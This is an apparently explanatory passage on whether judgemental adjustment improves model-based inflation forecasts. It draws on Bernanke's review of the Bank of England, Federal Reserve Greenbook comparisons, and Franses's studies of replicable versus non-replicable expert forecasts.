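Assumed paths do not always involve judgement. A bank that always takes future interest rates from financial markets is following a rule that anybody can apply. Its staff use judgement if they think the markets are wrong and substitute a different path.

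Adjustments to equations are the most common kind and the easiest to show in numbers. Suppose a model gives an inflation forecast of 2.4 per cent for next year, but its recent forecasts have been 0.5 percentage points too low on average. The forecaster thinks that part of this shortfall will continue, and carries 0.3 points forward:

$$2.4 + 0.3 = 2.7$$

Economists call the 0.3 an add factor or an intercept correction, because it has the same effect as raising the constant in the equation. Carrying forward the full 0.5 would treat every recent miss as a lasting fault in the model, though some were probably noise. Adding 0.3 is right on average if lasting faults account for 60 per cent of the variance of such shortfalls. The adjusted forecast will be more accurate than the model's if inflation turns out above 2.55 per cent.

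If the forecaster had written beforehand "always carry forward 60 per cent of the average miss over the past four quarters", the forecast would still be 2.7, but the adjustment would be a rule that another person could apply and researchers could test on past data.

### How staff put a forecast together

For *The Role of Models and Probabilities in the Monetary Policy Process*, Sims (2002) interviewed staff and a few policymakers at the Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank (ECB), the Bank of England and Sweden's Riksbank. He found that "subjective" forecasting by specialists played an important part at all four banks. For example, one economist follows consumer spending, another investment and a third prices, and each studies the data for that sector and forecasts it.

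The separate forecasts have to fit together. If the spending specialist expects faster growth, the other forecasts must account for firms needing more workers, which raises household income and so raises spending again. Staff therefore revise the forecasts over several rounds until they are consistent. A model can do this in one step, but only for the links its builders included.

The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) sets out a procedure in which models have a larger formal role. Four times a year, staff do roughly the following:

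1. They fix the assumed paths. Market prices supply the path of the policy rate (Bank Rate) and of wholesale energy prices, the energy regulator's projections supply other energy costs, and taxes and public spending follow announced government policy.
2. They estimate the quarter that has just ended and the current one with statistical models. For inflation, these models forecast detailed components of the CPI. For GDP and the labour market, they combine official figures with business surveys.
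3. They forecast the next three years with COMPASS, a model of the whole economy built from assumptions about how households and firms behave. It has to start from the results of step 2.
4. They use other models for things that COMPASS leaves out or treats crudely, such as unemployment, wages and bank lending.
5. They adjust the results where they think the models are missing something.
6. They propose the forecast to the Monetary Policy Committee, whose nine members set Bank Rate.

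Judgement can enter at any of these steps, but it has the least room in the first two, because the paths in step 1 mostly follow rules and the estimates for the first two quarters come mainly from recent data.

The committee's role has changed recently. Its members used to work on the forecast with the staff until it represented their "best collective judgement". Now the staff propose a central forecast, and a majority of the committee must agree that it is a reasonable baseline. Members can therefore accept it as a starting point for discussion without claiming it is what they expect.

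### Adjustments that accumulate

The change followed a review that the Bank commissioned from Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014. His report, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024), drew on about 60 interviews and on forecast meetings he attended before the interest-rate decision of November 2023.

He found that COMPASS was the Bank's main model mostly in name. Staff no longer used it to predict the effects of interest rates, and perhaps its most important remaining function was to add up the results of other models and people's judgements. Staff often had to copy numbers from one model to another by hand. This left them little time to repair the models, and poorly maintained models needed more adjustments.

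He mainly criticised how judgement built up over time. Staff began each forecast by updating the previous one with new data, and they usually kept the old adjustments and added new ones. For example, committee members had come to believe that high inflation was raising wages by more, and for longer, than the models implied, so they raised the forecasts for both inflation and wages. Although that was a sensible response to the evidence, a wage equation that needs the same correction every quarter is probably wrong, and the corrections make this harder to notice.

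Bernanke called the habit of making small changes to the last forecast "incrementalism". Its effect is easy to see if a forecaster moves only part of the way towards a new view each time:

$$F_t = F_{t-1} + \lambda\,(G_t - F_{t-1})$$

Here $F_t$ is the published forecast, $G_t$ is the forecast that a fresh start would give, and $\lambda$ is the share of the gap between the previous published forecast and $G_t$ that the forecaster closes each round. If a fresh start would raise the inflation forecast from 2 to 4 per cent and $\lambda = 0.5$, the published forecasts over the next three rounds are 3.0, 3.5 and 3.75 per cent. Anyone who saw the first revision could have predicted the next two, and the bank would have set interest rates for several months using forecasts that were too low.

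Revising the forecast in small steps also limits the effect of noise in new data and re-estimated equations, which would make the forecast jump about if staff started afresh each quarter. Bernanke agreed that gradual changes are usually right, but he worried about periods when the economy itself is changing. He recommended that staff regularly identify large errors, trace them to models, judgements or assumptions, and meet the committee to consider replacing whatever had failed.

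It is hard to say how much incrementalism harmed the forecasts. The Bank of England kept records of its judgements, but its systems could not easily separate the effects of judgement on past errors from those of the models. The Bank later tested whether its forecasts for 2015 to 2025 had made good use of the information available at the time. It found signs that its forecasts for GDP, wages and unemployment had not, but did not list inflation among them. Either slow revision or a badly specified model would produce this result.

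### Reactions to the Review

Aikman and Barwell's *The Bernanke Review* collects responses to Bernanke's report from academics and market economists, many of whom had worked at the Bank. Hendry and Muellbauer (2024), in *A Review of the Bernanke Report on Economic Forecasting*, thought the report, though diplomatically worded, exposed "deep-seated failings", and they identified a few more. Several others argued that it should have gone further and recommended giving the forecast to the staff.

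Jack Meaning, of Barclays, pointed out that nine committee members with different views had to agree on one set of numbers. One member might accept higher wage growth if another accepted lower equilibrium unemployment. Each member's view of the economy could be consistent, but the compromise might not be, and no member would fully believe it. Meaning wanted staff to produce the forecast, so that each member could explain how their own view differed from it.

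Francesca Monti, who used to lead macroeconomic modelling at the Bank, wanted staff to begin each forecast round from scratch. She also argued that separating the staff's forecast from the committee's would let the Bank measure separately how well its models and its judgements had performed. She thought the Bank was unlikely to consider such a radical change, but the baseline its staff now propose is a partial step towards it. Ben Nabarro, of Citi, put more value on agreement, arguing that sound policy needs a collective judgement reached through debate, not just nine individual views.

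The most sceptical response to Bernanke's proposed inquests came from Adrian Pagan, an econometrician who had reviewed the Bank's modelling two decades earlier. Economists had tried the same thing after the forecast failures of the 1970s. In Pagan's experience, they rarely learned much about particular equations and mostly ended up with broad explanations, such as "expectations are important". He thought a central bank should study its failures, but not too often.

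Pagan also cited David Hendry's finding that single equations fail mainly because their constants shift. The constant often absorbs unobservable quantities that can change, such as the NAIRU. This is a good argument for intercept corrections, because they adjust the part of the equation that most often goes wrong. It also supports Bernanke's concern, since a successful correction can keep a forecast accurate for years without anyone finding out what has shifted.

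The Bank of England (2024) promised to act on all twelve of Bernanke's recommendations. But Aikman and Barwell quote an unnamed economist who doubted that better procedures would have made much difference to policy during the inflation surge. This economist thought the Bank would have based its decisions on its beliefs about the economy, however it had presented the forecast.

### People against models

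Few studies directly test whether judgement improves forecasts, because banks seldom publish their models' unadjusted forecasts. The Federal Reserve is a partial exception. Its staff ran a large model of the US economy alongside the Greenbook, their judgement-based forecast. Sims compared the two from 1979 to 1995 and found that the Greenbook's inflation forecasts were somewhat more accurate. The comparison is useful because both forecasts came from the same institution, so differences in access to data or to policymakers should have been small. However, it can't show that judgement would also have beaten a better model.

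Most professional forecasters use models but adjust the results, so the average of their survey answers is largely a judgement-based forecast. Ang, Bekaert and Wei compared surveys with the interest-rate models discussed earlier, with Phillips curves, and with autoregressions and other equations that use only past inflation. They forecast US inflation a year ahead on several price indexes, in test periods that began after 1985 and after 1995. Surveys were generally the most accurate. Combining them with the other forecasts improved accuracy little, and the combinations gave the surveys the most weight.

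One of the surveys, the University of Michigan's, asks ordinary households, and its forecasts were only slightly worse than the professionals'. Few households follow the output gap or model the bond market, so specialised knowledge can't be the whole reason surveys forecast well.

Jon Faust and Jonathan Wright tested a simpler explanation in 2013, in a handbook chapter called *Forecasting Inflation*. They compared a wide range of statistical methods with surveys and the Greenbook, using real-time data. The judgement-based forecasts won, often by a wide margin. Faust and Wright then built a forecast that took only two numbers from a survey, its estimate $\hat\pi_t$ of inflation in the current quarter and its long-run forecast $\tau$. Inflation moves smoothly from one to the other:

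$$\hat\pi_{t+h} = \tau + \rho^h(\hat\pi_t - \tau)$$

Suppose the survey puts current inflation at 4 per cent and long-run inflation at 2, and the gap halves every quarter ($\rho = 0.5$). The forecasts for the next four quarters are then 3.0, 2.5, 2.25 and 2.13 per cent, which average about 2.5.

This glide path was about as accurate as the surveys' own forecasts for those quarters, and at least as good as the forecasts from models. So people's judgement seems to have been valuable in estimating where inflation was and where it would eventually settle. Their detailed views about what would happen in between added little to what a simple formula could produce from those two estimates.

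### The Bank of England against its own model

The Bank of England used real-time data to compare its forecasts from February 2015 to August 2025 with four alternatives: COMPASS without the additional models and judgement, an autoregression, a 20-variable Bayesian VAR, and the average of a survey of outside forecasters. The top row of the table gives the Bank's RMSE for CPI inflation in percentage points. The other rows give each alternative's RMSE divided by the Bank's, so a number above 1 means the Bank did better.

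| | Current quarter | 1 year ahead | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England's RMSE | 0.2 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Autoregression | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Bayesian VAR | 5.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| COMPASS alone | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Outside forecasters | – | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The Bank was far better at estimating inflation in the current quarter. Much of that advantage probably came from data, because its staff use monthly figures and detailed prices, and at that horizon they rely mostly on the statistical models in step 2. One year ahead, the Bank was slightly more accurate than the autoregression and the VAR, and as accurate as COMPASS. At two and three years, COMPASS alone was slightly more accurate than the full process, with an RMSE of roughly 3.0 points compared with 3.3 or 3.4.

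The Bank describes its performance at those longer horizons as broadly similar to that of all the models, which is fair given the size of the gap. The table shows no sign that judgement improved the Bank's inflation forecasts beyond the first year, even though the period was full of unusual situations, when adjusting a model by judgement is supposed to be most useful.

COMPASS benefited somewhat from hindsight. Staff re-estimated it each quarter using only the data available at the time, but they used the latest version, whose improved treatment of energy draws on the experience of recent years, so the Bank could not have run that model in 2021. The results also depend heavily on one episode. The Bank's RMSE one year ahead was 0.6 points in 2015–19 and 3.7 in 2022–25.

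Judgement was more clearly useful for GDP during the pandemic. All three models had RMSEs around three times the Bank's for growth in the year to the current quarter, and the Bank credits its staff's judgement for much of the difference. Equations estimated on past data could not allow for lockdowns, which had no precedent, but a person could look at which businesses had to close.

The Bank forecast unemployment much less accurately than a simple autoregression, whose RMSE for the current quarter was only 0.3 times the Bank's. Part of the reason was a rule that the Bank must assume the government will do what it has announced, which left no room for judgement. In February 2021, the Bank therefore assumed that the scheme paying furloughed workers' wages would end on schedule, although an extension was widely expected. The government announced one shortly afterwards, and unemployment stayed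 well below the forecast.

### Central banks against private forecasters

Comparing a central bank's forecasts with private ones tests whether the central bank has an advantage, such as a larger staff or better information. It does not test judgement against models, because private forecasters use judgement too.

Christina and David Romer (2000), in *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, found a large one. They compared Greenbook forecasts up to 1991 with several private forecasts by estimating

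$$\pi = a + b_SF_S + b_PF_P + e$$

where $\pi$ is actual inflation, $F_S$ is the staff's forecast and $F_P$ is a private one. If both forecasts contained useful information that the other lacked, both coefficients would be positive. In fact, $b_S$ was close to 1 and $b_P$ was close to 0. Someone who had seen both forecasts should have ignored the private one.

The advantage did not last. Chudik and Martínez García, in *Fed's forecasting edge ebbed prepandemic, persisted in downside inflation surprises* (2026), compared 318 staff forecasts from July 1980 to December 2019 with the Blue Chip consensus, an average of private forecasts, from the same months. Both predicted CPI inflation over the next four quarters. The mean squared error was 1.63 for the staff, 1.58 for Blue Chip and 1.54 for the average of the two forecasts. The root mean squared errors were 1.28, 1.26 and 1.24 percentage points,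 so the differences are tiny.

The gain from averaging is small because the two forecasts usually made similar errors. If neither was biased, the three figures imply that their errors had a correlation of about 0.92, and that the most accurate weighted average would have put about 40 per cent of the weight on the staff forecast and 60 per cent on Blue Chip. In the Romers' data, the best weighting put almost all the weight on the staff forecast.

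The large misses differed more. The table shows the error, actual inflation minus the forecast, at four points in the distribution.

| Percentile of the errors | Fed staff | Blue Chip | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | −2.63 | −2.61 | −2.51 |
| 10th | −1.84 | −2.04 | −1.93 |
| 90th | 1.61 | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| 95th | 2.17 | 1.60 | 1.87 |

In one forecast out of twenty, inflation exceeded the staff's forecast by at least 2.17 points, compared with 1.60 for the private Blue Chip forecasts. A central bank mainly worried about underestimating inflation would therefore have preferred Blue Chip. The staff did slightly better at the 10th percentile, where inflation was lower than forecast.

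Chudik and Martínez García also calculated the mean squared error over successive groups of 100 forecasts, each covering about 12 years. The staff did better in the early part of the sample, but Blue Chip generally did better from the early 2000s. The staff's forecasts moved more sharply and departed further from recent inflation, which Chudik and Martínez García interpret as greater use of judgement. This did not always make the forecasts more accurate. During the deflation scare of the early 2000s, some of the staff's forecasts differed clearly from the private ones and turned out to be wrong.

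The two American studies used different price indexes and years, so comparing them doesn't precisely measure the decline in the Fed's advantage. The change within the later study is better evidence, and other research that Chudik and Martínez García cite also found a decline. But forecasts made eight times a year for the next four quarters overlap heavily, and 318 of them cover fewer than 40 separate years.

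The Bank of England and private forecasters have been almost equally accurate in forecasting British inflation. Bernanke compared the Bank's one-year-ahead inflation forecasts with a private consensus and with the forecasts of five other central banks. The table gives root-mean-square errors (RMSEs) in percentage points.

| | 2015–19 | 2020 Q1–2021 Q1 | 2021 Q2–2023 Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 1.02 | 4.60 |
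| Private UK consensus | 0.62 | 1.25 | 4.67 |
| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 0.96 | 4.99 |
| Sweden | 0.38 | 1.12 | 5.01 |
| Canada | 0.41 | 1.30 | 3.07 |
| Norway | 1.02 | 0.71 | 3.63 |
| New Zealand | 0.65 | 0.46 | 4.22 |

The forecast errors of the Bank and the UK consensus had a correlation of 0.97. The two groups may have shared mistaken beliefs, or the shocks may have been unpredictable. Comparing forecasters can't separate these explanations.

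The ranking of the central banks changed between periods. Sweden had the lowest error in the first period and the highest in the last, while Norway went from the highest to the second lowest. Skill is unlikely to change that quickly. Countries also faced different shocks and use different price indexes, and Pagan objected that the comparison should have allowed for how volatile each country's inflation was.

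### Where the accuracy comes from

A forecaster may score well because of better judgement, more data, a better estimate of current inflation or inside knowledge of policy. These causes are hard to separate, but some of the studies give clues.

The estimate of current inflation matters because a forecast for the next four quarters starts from it. In making that estimate, people can use information that quarterly models lack, such as this week's petrol prices or a tax change due next month. The Bank of England's best results were for the current quarter, and the glide path also depends on a good starting point. However, in Faust and Wright's 2009 study, better knowledge of the current state of the economy explained most of the Greenbook's lead for GDP growth but did not explain its lead for inflation.

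Something else must have helped there, plausibly knowledge of where inflation would settle. In the 1980s and 1990s, a forecaster who read that the Federal Reserve was determined to keep inflation low could lower the long-run forecast. Forecasts from a model estimated on 1970s data would have taken years to adjust. Such knowledge would also explain the success of the Michigan survey, since households could see that inflation had fallen and might stay low. This fairly simple kind of judgement is most valuable after a change that the model's data do not yet reflect.

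More data may have helped too. The Romers attributed the Greenbook's lead to the broader information behind it, and the Federal Reserve had more economists than any private forecaster. But Bernanke and Boivin found that averaging the Greenbook's forecasts for the next quarter with those of a factor model made them more accurate, so the staff had not used all the information in the data.

Inside knowledge of policy probably matters less for forecasting inflation one year ahead than three years ahead, because interest rates affect inflation slowly. It might still explain part of the Federal Reserve staff's early lead over private forecasters. The Federal Reserve began to announce its interest-rate decisions in 1994 and has since published much more about its intentions, so private forecasters now have less to guess. The staff's lead faded over roughly the same period. However, private forecasters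 also gained faster access to data, and inflation became so stable that there was less for anyone to predict. The available comparisons cannot show which change mattered most.

### Staff forecasts and policymakers' projections

All the American results above are for forecasts by Federal Reserve staff, who prepare the Greenbook with little or no input from policymakers. Policymakers see it before they meet. Their own projections appear four times a year in the *Summary of Economic Projections*, which lists each participant's projections without names. These are not an official view of the committee, though news reports often call them "the Fed's forecast".

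The projections also differ in what they predict, because each participant assumes that interest rates will follow the path he or she considers appropriate. Someone who wants inflation to return to 2 per cent will choose a path that achieves this, so the projection for two or three years ahead will usually be close to 2 per cent. A participant who is worried about inflation may write down the same figure as a colleague who is not, but with higher interest rates. Most of the information is therefore in the path of interest rates, which a table of errors in the inflation projections would leave out.

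Christina and David Romer (2008), in *The FOMC versus the Staff*, tested whether policymakers improved on the staff's forecasts. They used the same type of equation as before, replacing the private forecast with the policymakers' projections. The staff's inflation forecast again deserved nearly all the weight, and the policymakers' projections added essentially nothing. Policymakers' experience may still improve their decisions, for instance by helping them weigh one risk against another.

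The Bank of England's published forecast has the opposite problem, because it uses the interest rates that markets expect rather than those the committee prefers. If it shows inflation below 2 per cent in three years, this may mean that the committee thinks the rates markets expect are too high, not that it expects inflation to miss the target. Bernanke considered whether members could use judgement to offset an assumption they disagreed with, but warned that this would mislead markets about the interest rates needed to meet the target.

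The choice of assumptions can greatly affect a forecast's measured accuracy. In November 2022, the Bank forecast a long but mild recession, which did not happen. Bernanke attributes part of the error to assumptions the committee had not chosen. Scoring the forecast would count the whole error against the Bank, including the part that came from an assumed path its policymakers may never have expected.

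## Whether a judgement-based forecast can be reproduced

A forecast is replicable if another person can regenerate it from the stated data and method. Anyone with the price index can regenerate a random-walk forecast. Bernanke and Boivin described the Federal Reserve's Greenbook forecast as a "black box". Nobody outside the Fed can regenerate it, and Fed staff would probably struggle to do so a few years later, because much of it depends on decisions they made without a written rule.

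Franses, McAleer and Legerstee (2009), in *Expert opinion versus expertise in forecasting*, call a forecast from an econometric model replicable and an expert's opinion non-replicable. They compare expertise to a trade secret that even the expert may be unable to put into numbers. Their distinction is roughly right, but an adjustment that follows a written rule is replicable even though a person thought of it, and a model's forecast is not replicable if nobody recorded which data it used.

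### Four things people may want

Someone who asks for a reproducible forecast may want to produce the same number again, explain it in economic terms, measure its accuracy once the outcome is known, or test the method on earlier periods. It can be possible to do some of these things but not others.

| Forecast | Regenerate | Explain | Score | Test on the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
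| Neural network with published code and data | Yes | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| Greenbook | No | In words | Yes, after about five years | No |
| Model forecast plus a logged adjustment | Yes | If the log includes reasons | Yes | Only the model |
| Forecast that nobody archived | No | Perhaps | No | No |

If a log shows that staff added 0.3 percentage points to a model forecast of 2.4 per cent, a reader can reproduce the final forecast of 2.7 per cent, but cannot work out from the log what the same staff would have added in 1975.

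### The complaint against the black box

Because nobody can rerun a judgement-based forecast, critics can argue three things, not all equally strong: that its errors have no traceable cause, that nobody can test the method on other periods, and that nobody can tell skill from luck or from a wish to support a policy.

A judgement-based forecast cannot be reproduced as a whole, but parts of it sometimes can. An institution that keeps its models and old data can rerun the models without the judgement.

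Tracing an error requires good records more than it requires a rerun. Let $M$ be the model's forecast, $A$ the adjustment and $F = M + A$ the final forecast. Then

$$\pi - F = (\pi - M) - A$$

Suppose the model forecast inflation of 2.4 per cent, staff added 0.3 percentage points, and inflation was 2.9 per cent. The model missed by 0.5 points, and the adjustment removed 0.3 points of that error. Staff can also check the paths they assumed for variables such as energy prices. *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026) describes how Bank of England staff use models to estimate how much of a miss came from surprises in those paths. For energy prices, the estimate is only as reliable as the model's account of how they affect inflation. Rerunning a forecast may not explain the miss, as Pagan found with the forecast failures of the 1970s.

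Judgement-based forecasts are hard to reproduce for past periods because nobody today can forecast the inflation of 1975 as if they did not know what happened. A long archive of real forecasts is a partial substitute. Forecasts archived when they were made cannot contain hindsight, which is a constant danger in simulated tests, but the methods behind them change over time. The Bank of England's forecasts since the 1990s, for example, assumed a constant interest rate until August 2004 and a path from financial markets afterwards, and the Bank replaced its main model in 2011.

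Archived forecasts are also easy to score, even for someone who doesn't know how they were made. In August 2022 the Bank forecast inflation of 13.1 per cent for the last quarter of the year. The actual rate was 10.8 per cent, so the forecast was 2.3 percentage points too high.

Researchers can test whether a forecaster reacts too little to news by checking whether outcomes tend to exceed the forecast after an upward revision. Abiry and colleagues regressed the Bank's inflation forecast errors on its latest revisions and found a coefficient of 0.21 one year ahead, with a standard error of 0.43. This result gives no evidence of under-reaction, but it is too imprecise to rule out substantial under-reaction.

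How reliably a good forecasting record indicates skill rather than luck depends mainly on how many separate episodes it covers. Four years of forecasts are weak evidence whether they come from a published model or a committee, but a researcher may be able to test the model over several more decades.

Policy aims are a more serious worry. In *Formalizing judgemental adjustment of model-based forecasts*, Franses (2006) notes that a forecast may be adjusted because the model's figure is inconvenient for a manager or a minister. A regular bias of this kind would in principle show in the average error, but a small one is hard to detect from few forecasts. Suppose a bank always lowered its one-year-ahead inflation forecast by 0.3 points for the sake of appearances. The Bank of England's errors at that horizon had an RMSE of 2.4 points over 39 forecasts. Even if the errors were independent, their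 average would have a standard error of about $2.4/\sqrt{39}$, or 0.4 points, so an outsider with only the final forecasts would have little chance of detecting the bias.

### Splitting a forecast in two

Franses, McAleer and Legerstee propose a way to study a forecast when its author has left no record of how much judgement went into it. In outline:

1. Collect the expert's forecasts $F_t$, along with public information that was available when the expert made each one. This can include recent inflation, recent growth and a model's forecast.
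2. Regress the forecasts on that information:

$$F_t = g_0 + g_1w_{1t} + \dots + g_kw_{kt} + e_t$$

3. Call the fitted value $\hat F_t$ the replicable part, since anyone with the same data can calculate it. The rest, $\hat e_t = F_t - \hat F_t$, is the non-replicable part.
4. Test whether each part helps to predict the outcome. Franses and colleagues use separate equations for this, but a single one shows the idea more simply:

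$$\pi_t = a + b\hat F_t + c\,\hat e_t + u_t$$

The non-replicable part is useless if $c$ is 0 and should get its full weight if $c$ is 1. If $c$ is in between, the expert tends to depart from the replicable part in the right direction but goes too far. Researchers need to correct the ordinary standard errors in such tests, which can be too small because $\hat F_t$ is itself an estimate.

The 2009 paper treats the non-replicable part as measurement error around the expert's true but unobserved expertise. Franses (2010), in *Decomposing bias in expert forecasts*, and later papers call it intuition. The calculation in steps 2 and 3 is the same either way, so it cannot show which name is right. Step 4 can show whether the non-replicable part contains useful information.

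Take four invented forecasts, made at widely separated dates, with the latest inflation rate as the only public information:

| Latest inflation | Forecast | Replicable part | Non-replicable part | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | +0.4 | 1.7 |
| 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 | −0.4 | 2.0 |
| 3.0 | 2.1 | 2.5 | −0.4 | 1.9 |
| 4.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 | +0.4 | 3.4 |

The regression in step 2 gives $\hat F = 1 + 0.5w$. The equation in step 4 gives $a = 0$, $b = 1$ and $c = 0.75$. The mean squared error is 0.14 for the replicable part and 0.06 for the actual forecasts, so the expert's departures from the rule helped. Shrinking each departure by a quarter would have reduced the error slightly, to 0.05.

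More generally, if $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, the two mean squared errors are

$$\text{final forecast: } s^2 + (1-c)^2v, \qquad \text{replicable part: } s^2 + c^2v$$

where $v$ is the average squared size of the non-replicable part and $s^2$ is the error that neither part can remove. The final forecast is more accurate only if $c$ is above 0.5. An expert can therefore have real insight, with a $c$ of 0.3, say, and still make the forecast worse by overreacting to it. (Four observations would of course be far too few to estimate any of this.)

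### What the method cannot separate

The split depends on which series the researcher puts into the regression. If staff always raise their forecast by a fixed amount when petrol prices rise, and the researcher leaves out petrol prices, the researcher will mistake a mechanical rule for intuition. Including too many series causes the opposite error. With 56 forecasts and all 128 series from FRED-MD, the regression could fit every forecast exactly, and there would appear to be no intuition.

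The replicable part can also contain judgement. Someone who reacts to each inflation figure by feel, but consistently, is easy to imitate with a regression. The fitted equation then summarises that person's habits well, even though they never followed a rule.

It is just as hard to tell whether an expert used a particular model. Franses and colleagues tried their method on a pharmaceutical company whose managers could change the sales forecasts they received from a statistical program. When the program's forecast was the only variable in the regression, its coefficient for one manager was 0.97, as though the manager followed it closely. When the regression also included recent sales and earlier forecast errors, the coefficient fell to 0.09.

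Legerstee, Franses and Paap (2011), in *Do experts incorporate statistical model forecasts and should they?*, explain that an expert may never look at the model's forecast but still use the same data, so the two forecasts move together. An expert who does look at it may use the data twice. For example, if a model has already raised its inflation forecast because oil prices rose, and staff add 0.3 points for the same reason, they count the effect of oil prices twice.

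A test for bias can have less power on the replicable part of experts' forecasts than on the forecasts themselves. Franses split experts' forecasts of monthly revenue at the airline KLM into a replicable part and intuition. He found some evidence of bias in the forecasts but none in the replicable part, and concluded that intuition had caused the bias. But at a two-month horizon, the coefficients in the bias tests, which would be 1 for unbiased forecasts, were almost the same, at 0.94 for the experts and 0.97 for the replicable part. The standard error for the replicable part was nearly three times as large, so the test was less able to detect bias there. The experts' forecasts were also clearly more accurate, with an RMSE of 8.7 compared with 11.6 for the replicable part.

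### Dutch official forecasts

The best evidence comes from the Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis (CPB), whose model could be rerun. The CPB makes the Dutch government's economic forecasts with a large macroeconomic model, and its experts adjust the results before publication. Franses, Kranendonk and Lanser (2011), in *One model and various experts*, re-created the model's unadjusted forecasts for 1997 to 2008 and compared them with the published ones. They could measure the experts' judgement by subtracting one forecast from the other, so they did not need to estimate it with a regression.

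The published forecasts were far more accurate than the model's, especially at short horizons. The model's forecasts were biased for a range of variables, and the experts often removed the bias. The experts adjusted upwards more often than downwards, and the size of their adjustments depended on the model's forecast, so a formula might have reproduced some of what they did. One adjustment did not predict the next, whereas at the Bank of England, Bernanke found that old adjustments tended to stay in the forecast.

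*On the optimality of expert-adjusted forecasts* (Kranendonk and Franses, 2007), an earlier study of ten variables, found that adjustment made the forecasts more accurate for almost all of them. It comes from the same bureau and shares two authors with the later study, so it adds only a little evidence.

These results show that the experts improved on this model, but a different starting point might have served them better. *Evaluating CPB's Forecasts* (Franses, 2014) combined the bureau's forecasts of ten variables with forecasts from simple autoregressions. The combination was significantly more accurate than the bureau's own forecast for four variables, and better than the autoregression for seven. For those four, the experts and their model had apparently missed information in the variable's past values. Franses suggests that the bureau might do better to adjust simple forecasts than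 those of its large model.

A researcher without access to the model must make much stronger assumptions. Franses and de Bruijn (2015), in *Benchmarking judgmentally adjusted forecasts*, studied an index of current Dutch GDP growth published by the Erasmus School of Economics, for quarters from late 2004 to mid-2015. They could not see the model's forecasts, so they estimated them from the final forecasts and the outcomes, assuming that the model and the judgement were independent and fixing the relative size of two kinds of error. The final forecast was closest to the outcome in 21 per cent of quarters, a no-change forecast in 35 per cent and the estimated model forecast in 44 per cent.

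The last figure is too favourable because its calculation uses the outcome itself, as Franses and de Bruijn acknowledge. Their conclusion that judgement was most useful at the start of recoveries is also doubtful, because they count only four of the nine quarters in which the final forecast did best as recovery. Two of those four are in 2012, when output was still lower than a year earlier, and the year-on-year fall deepened in the following quarters.

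### Taiwan

Chang, Franses and McAleer (2011), in *Evaluating Individual and Mean Non-Replicable Forecasts*, applied the regression method to 56 quarterly observations of inflation in Taiwan, from the third quarter of 1995 to the second quarter of 2009. They used forecasts from the government and two research institutes. They treated the previous quarter's inflation and growth, and all three forecasters' previous forecasts, as public information.

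| | Variation in forecasts explained | Mean squared error, final | Mean squared error, replicable part | Mean absolute error, final | Mean absolute error, replicable part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 68% | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Chung-Hua Institution | 62% | 1.41 | 1.33 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Taiwan Institute | 54% | 1.08 | 1.11 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Average of the three | 68% | 0.86 | 1.06 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

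(Chang and colleagues label the squared errors as RMSEs. That cannot be right, because an RMSE is never smaller than the mean absolute error of the same forecasts, and the government's figure is. They are probably mean squared errors.)

Intuition seems to have halved the squared error of the government's forecasts. It made little difference to the research institutes' errors, and the replicable part of Chung-Hua's forecasts had a slightly lower squared error than the forecasts themselves. Chang and colleagues conclude that forecasters' intuition greatly improves on models, but for inflation the improvement is clear only in the government's forecasts.

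Even the government's lead may have little to do with intuition. Chang and colleagues used its most recently revised forecasts, whereas the replicable part relies on data from the previous quarter. The Directorate-General of Budget, Accounting and Statistics, which makes these forecasts, also publishes the official figures, so its staff may have had newer data. The method would count the effect of that data as intuition.

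The government's forecasts were also too high by about a third of a percentage point on average, although they were the most accurate of the three. Forecasters could have removed most of that bias by subtracting a constant, but only once they knew about it.

*Evaluating macroeconomic forecasts* (Franses, McAleer and Legerstee, 2012) applied the approach to the Federal Reserve's policy committee, with a less favourable result. It found that the committee's intuition added nothing significant to forecasts of inflation, unemployment or growth, which agrees with the Romers' earlier comparison of policymakers and staff.

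### Judgement inside a model

A model's forecast is replicable only if someone has recorded the choices behind it. To regenerate a single inflation forecast from a factor model, another economist would need to know:

- which series went in, and in which vintage;
- how the forecaster transformed each series and dealt with outliers and gaps;
- the first month of the sample;
- how the forecaster chose the number of factors and lags.

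To reproduce a random forest, the economist would also need its settings and the starting value of the random-number generator. Each of these choices is a judgement unless a stated rule fixes it. If a paper leaves one out, readers may be unable to check the result without the code, as with the American study that Botha and colleagues questioned.

The Bank of England's benchmark models are good examples of how to document a forecast. Abiry and colleagues estimate the autoregression on data starting in the third quarter of 1997 and use the Bayesian information criterion to choose the number of lags, up to two. For COMPASS, the data start in 1987. They score every forecast against the figure published 13 quarters after the quarter being forecast, or the latest figure if that one isn't out yet. Another economist with the right data vintages could rebuild the autoregression from this description.

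Judgement is harder to remove from the larger models. The Bank ran COMPASS and a Bayesian VAR with and without the paths it had assumed in its own forecasts. The table gives each version's RMSE for inflation relative to the Bank's final forecast.

| | Current quarter | Next quarter | 1 year ahead | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPASS with assumed paths | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
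| COMPASS without them | 3.13 | 1.78 | 1.20 | 1.02 | 1.05 |
| Bayesian VAR with assumed paths | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| Bayesian VAR without them | 5.61 | 3.49 | 1.73 | 1.09 | 1.04 |

The ratios of 1.00 almost certainly mean that both models took the Bank's own short-term inflation forecasts as given, since two very different models are unlikely to match the Bank's accuracy this closely by chance. Abiry and colleagues describe those forecasts as nearly always the staff's best guesses, not mechanical results. So a model that the Bank calls "hands-free" seems to start from forecasts that staff judgement helped to set. COMPASS's small advantage over the final forecast at two and three years also depends on the assumed paths, without which it was slightly less accurate than the Bank.

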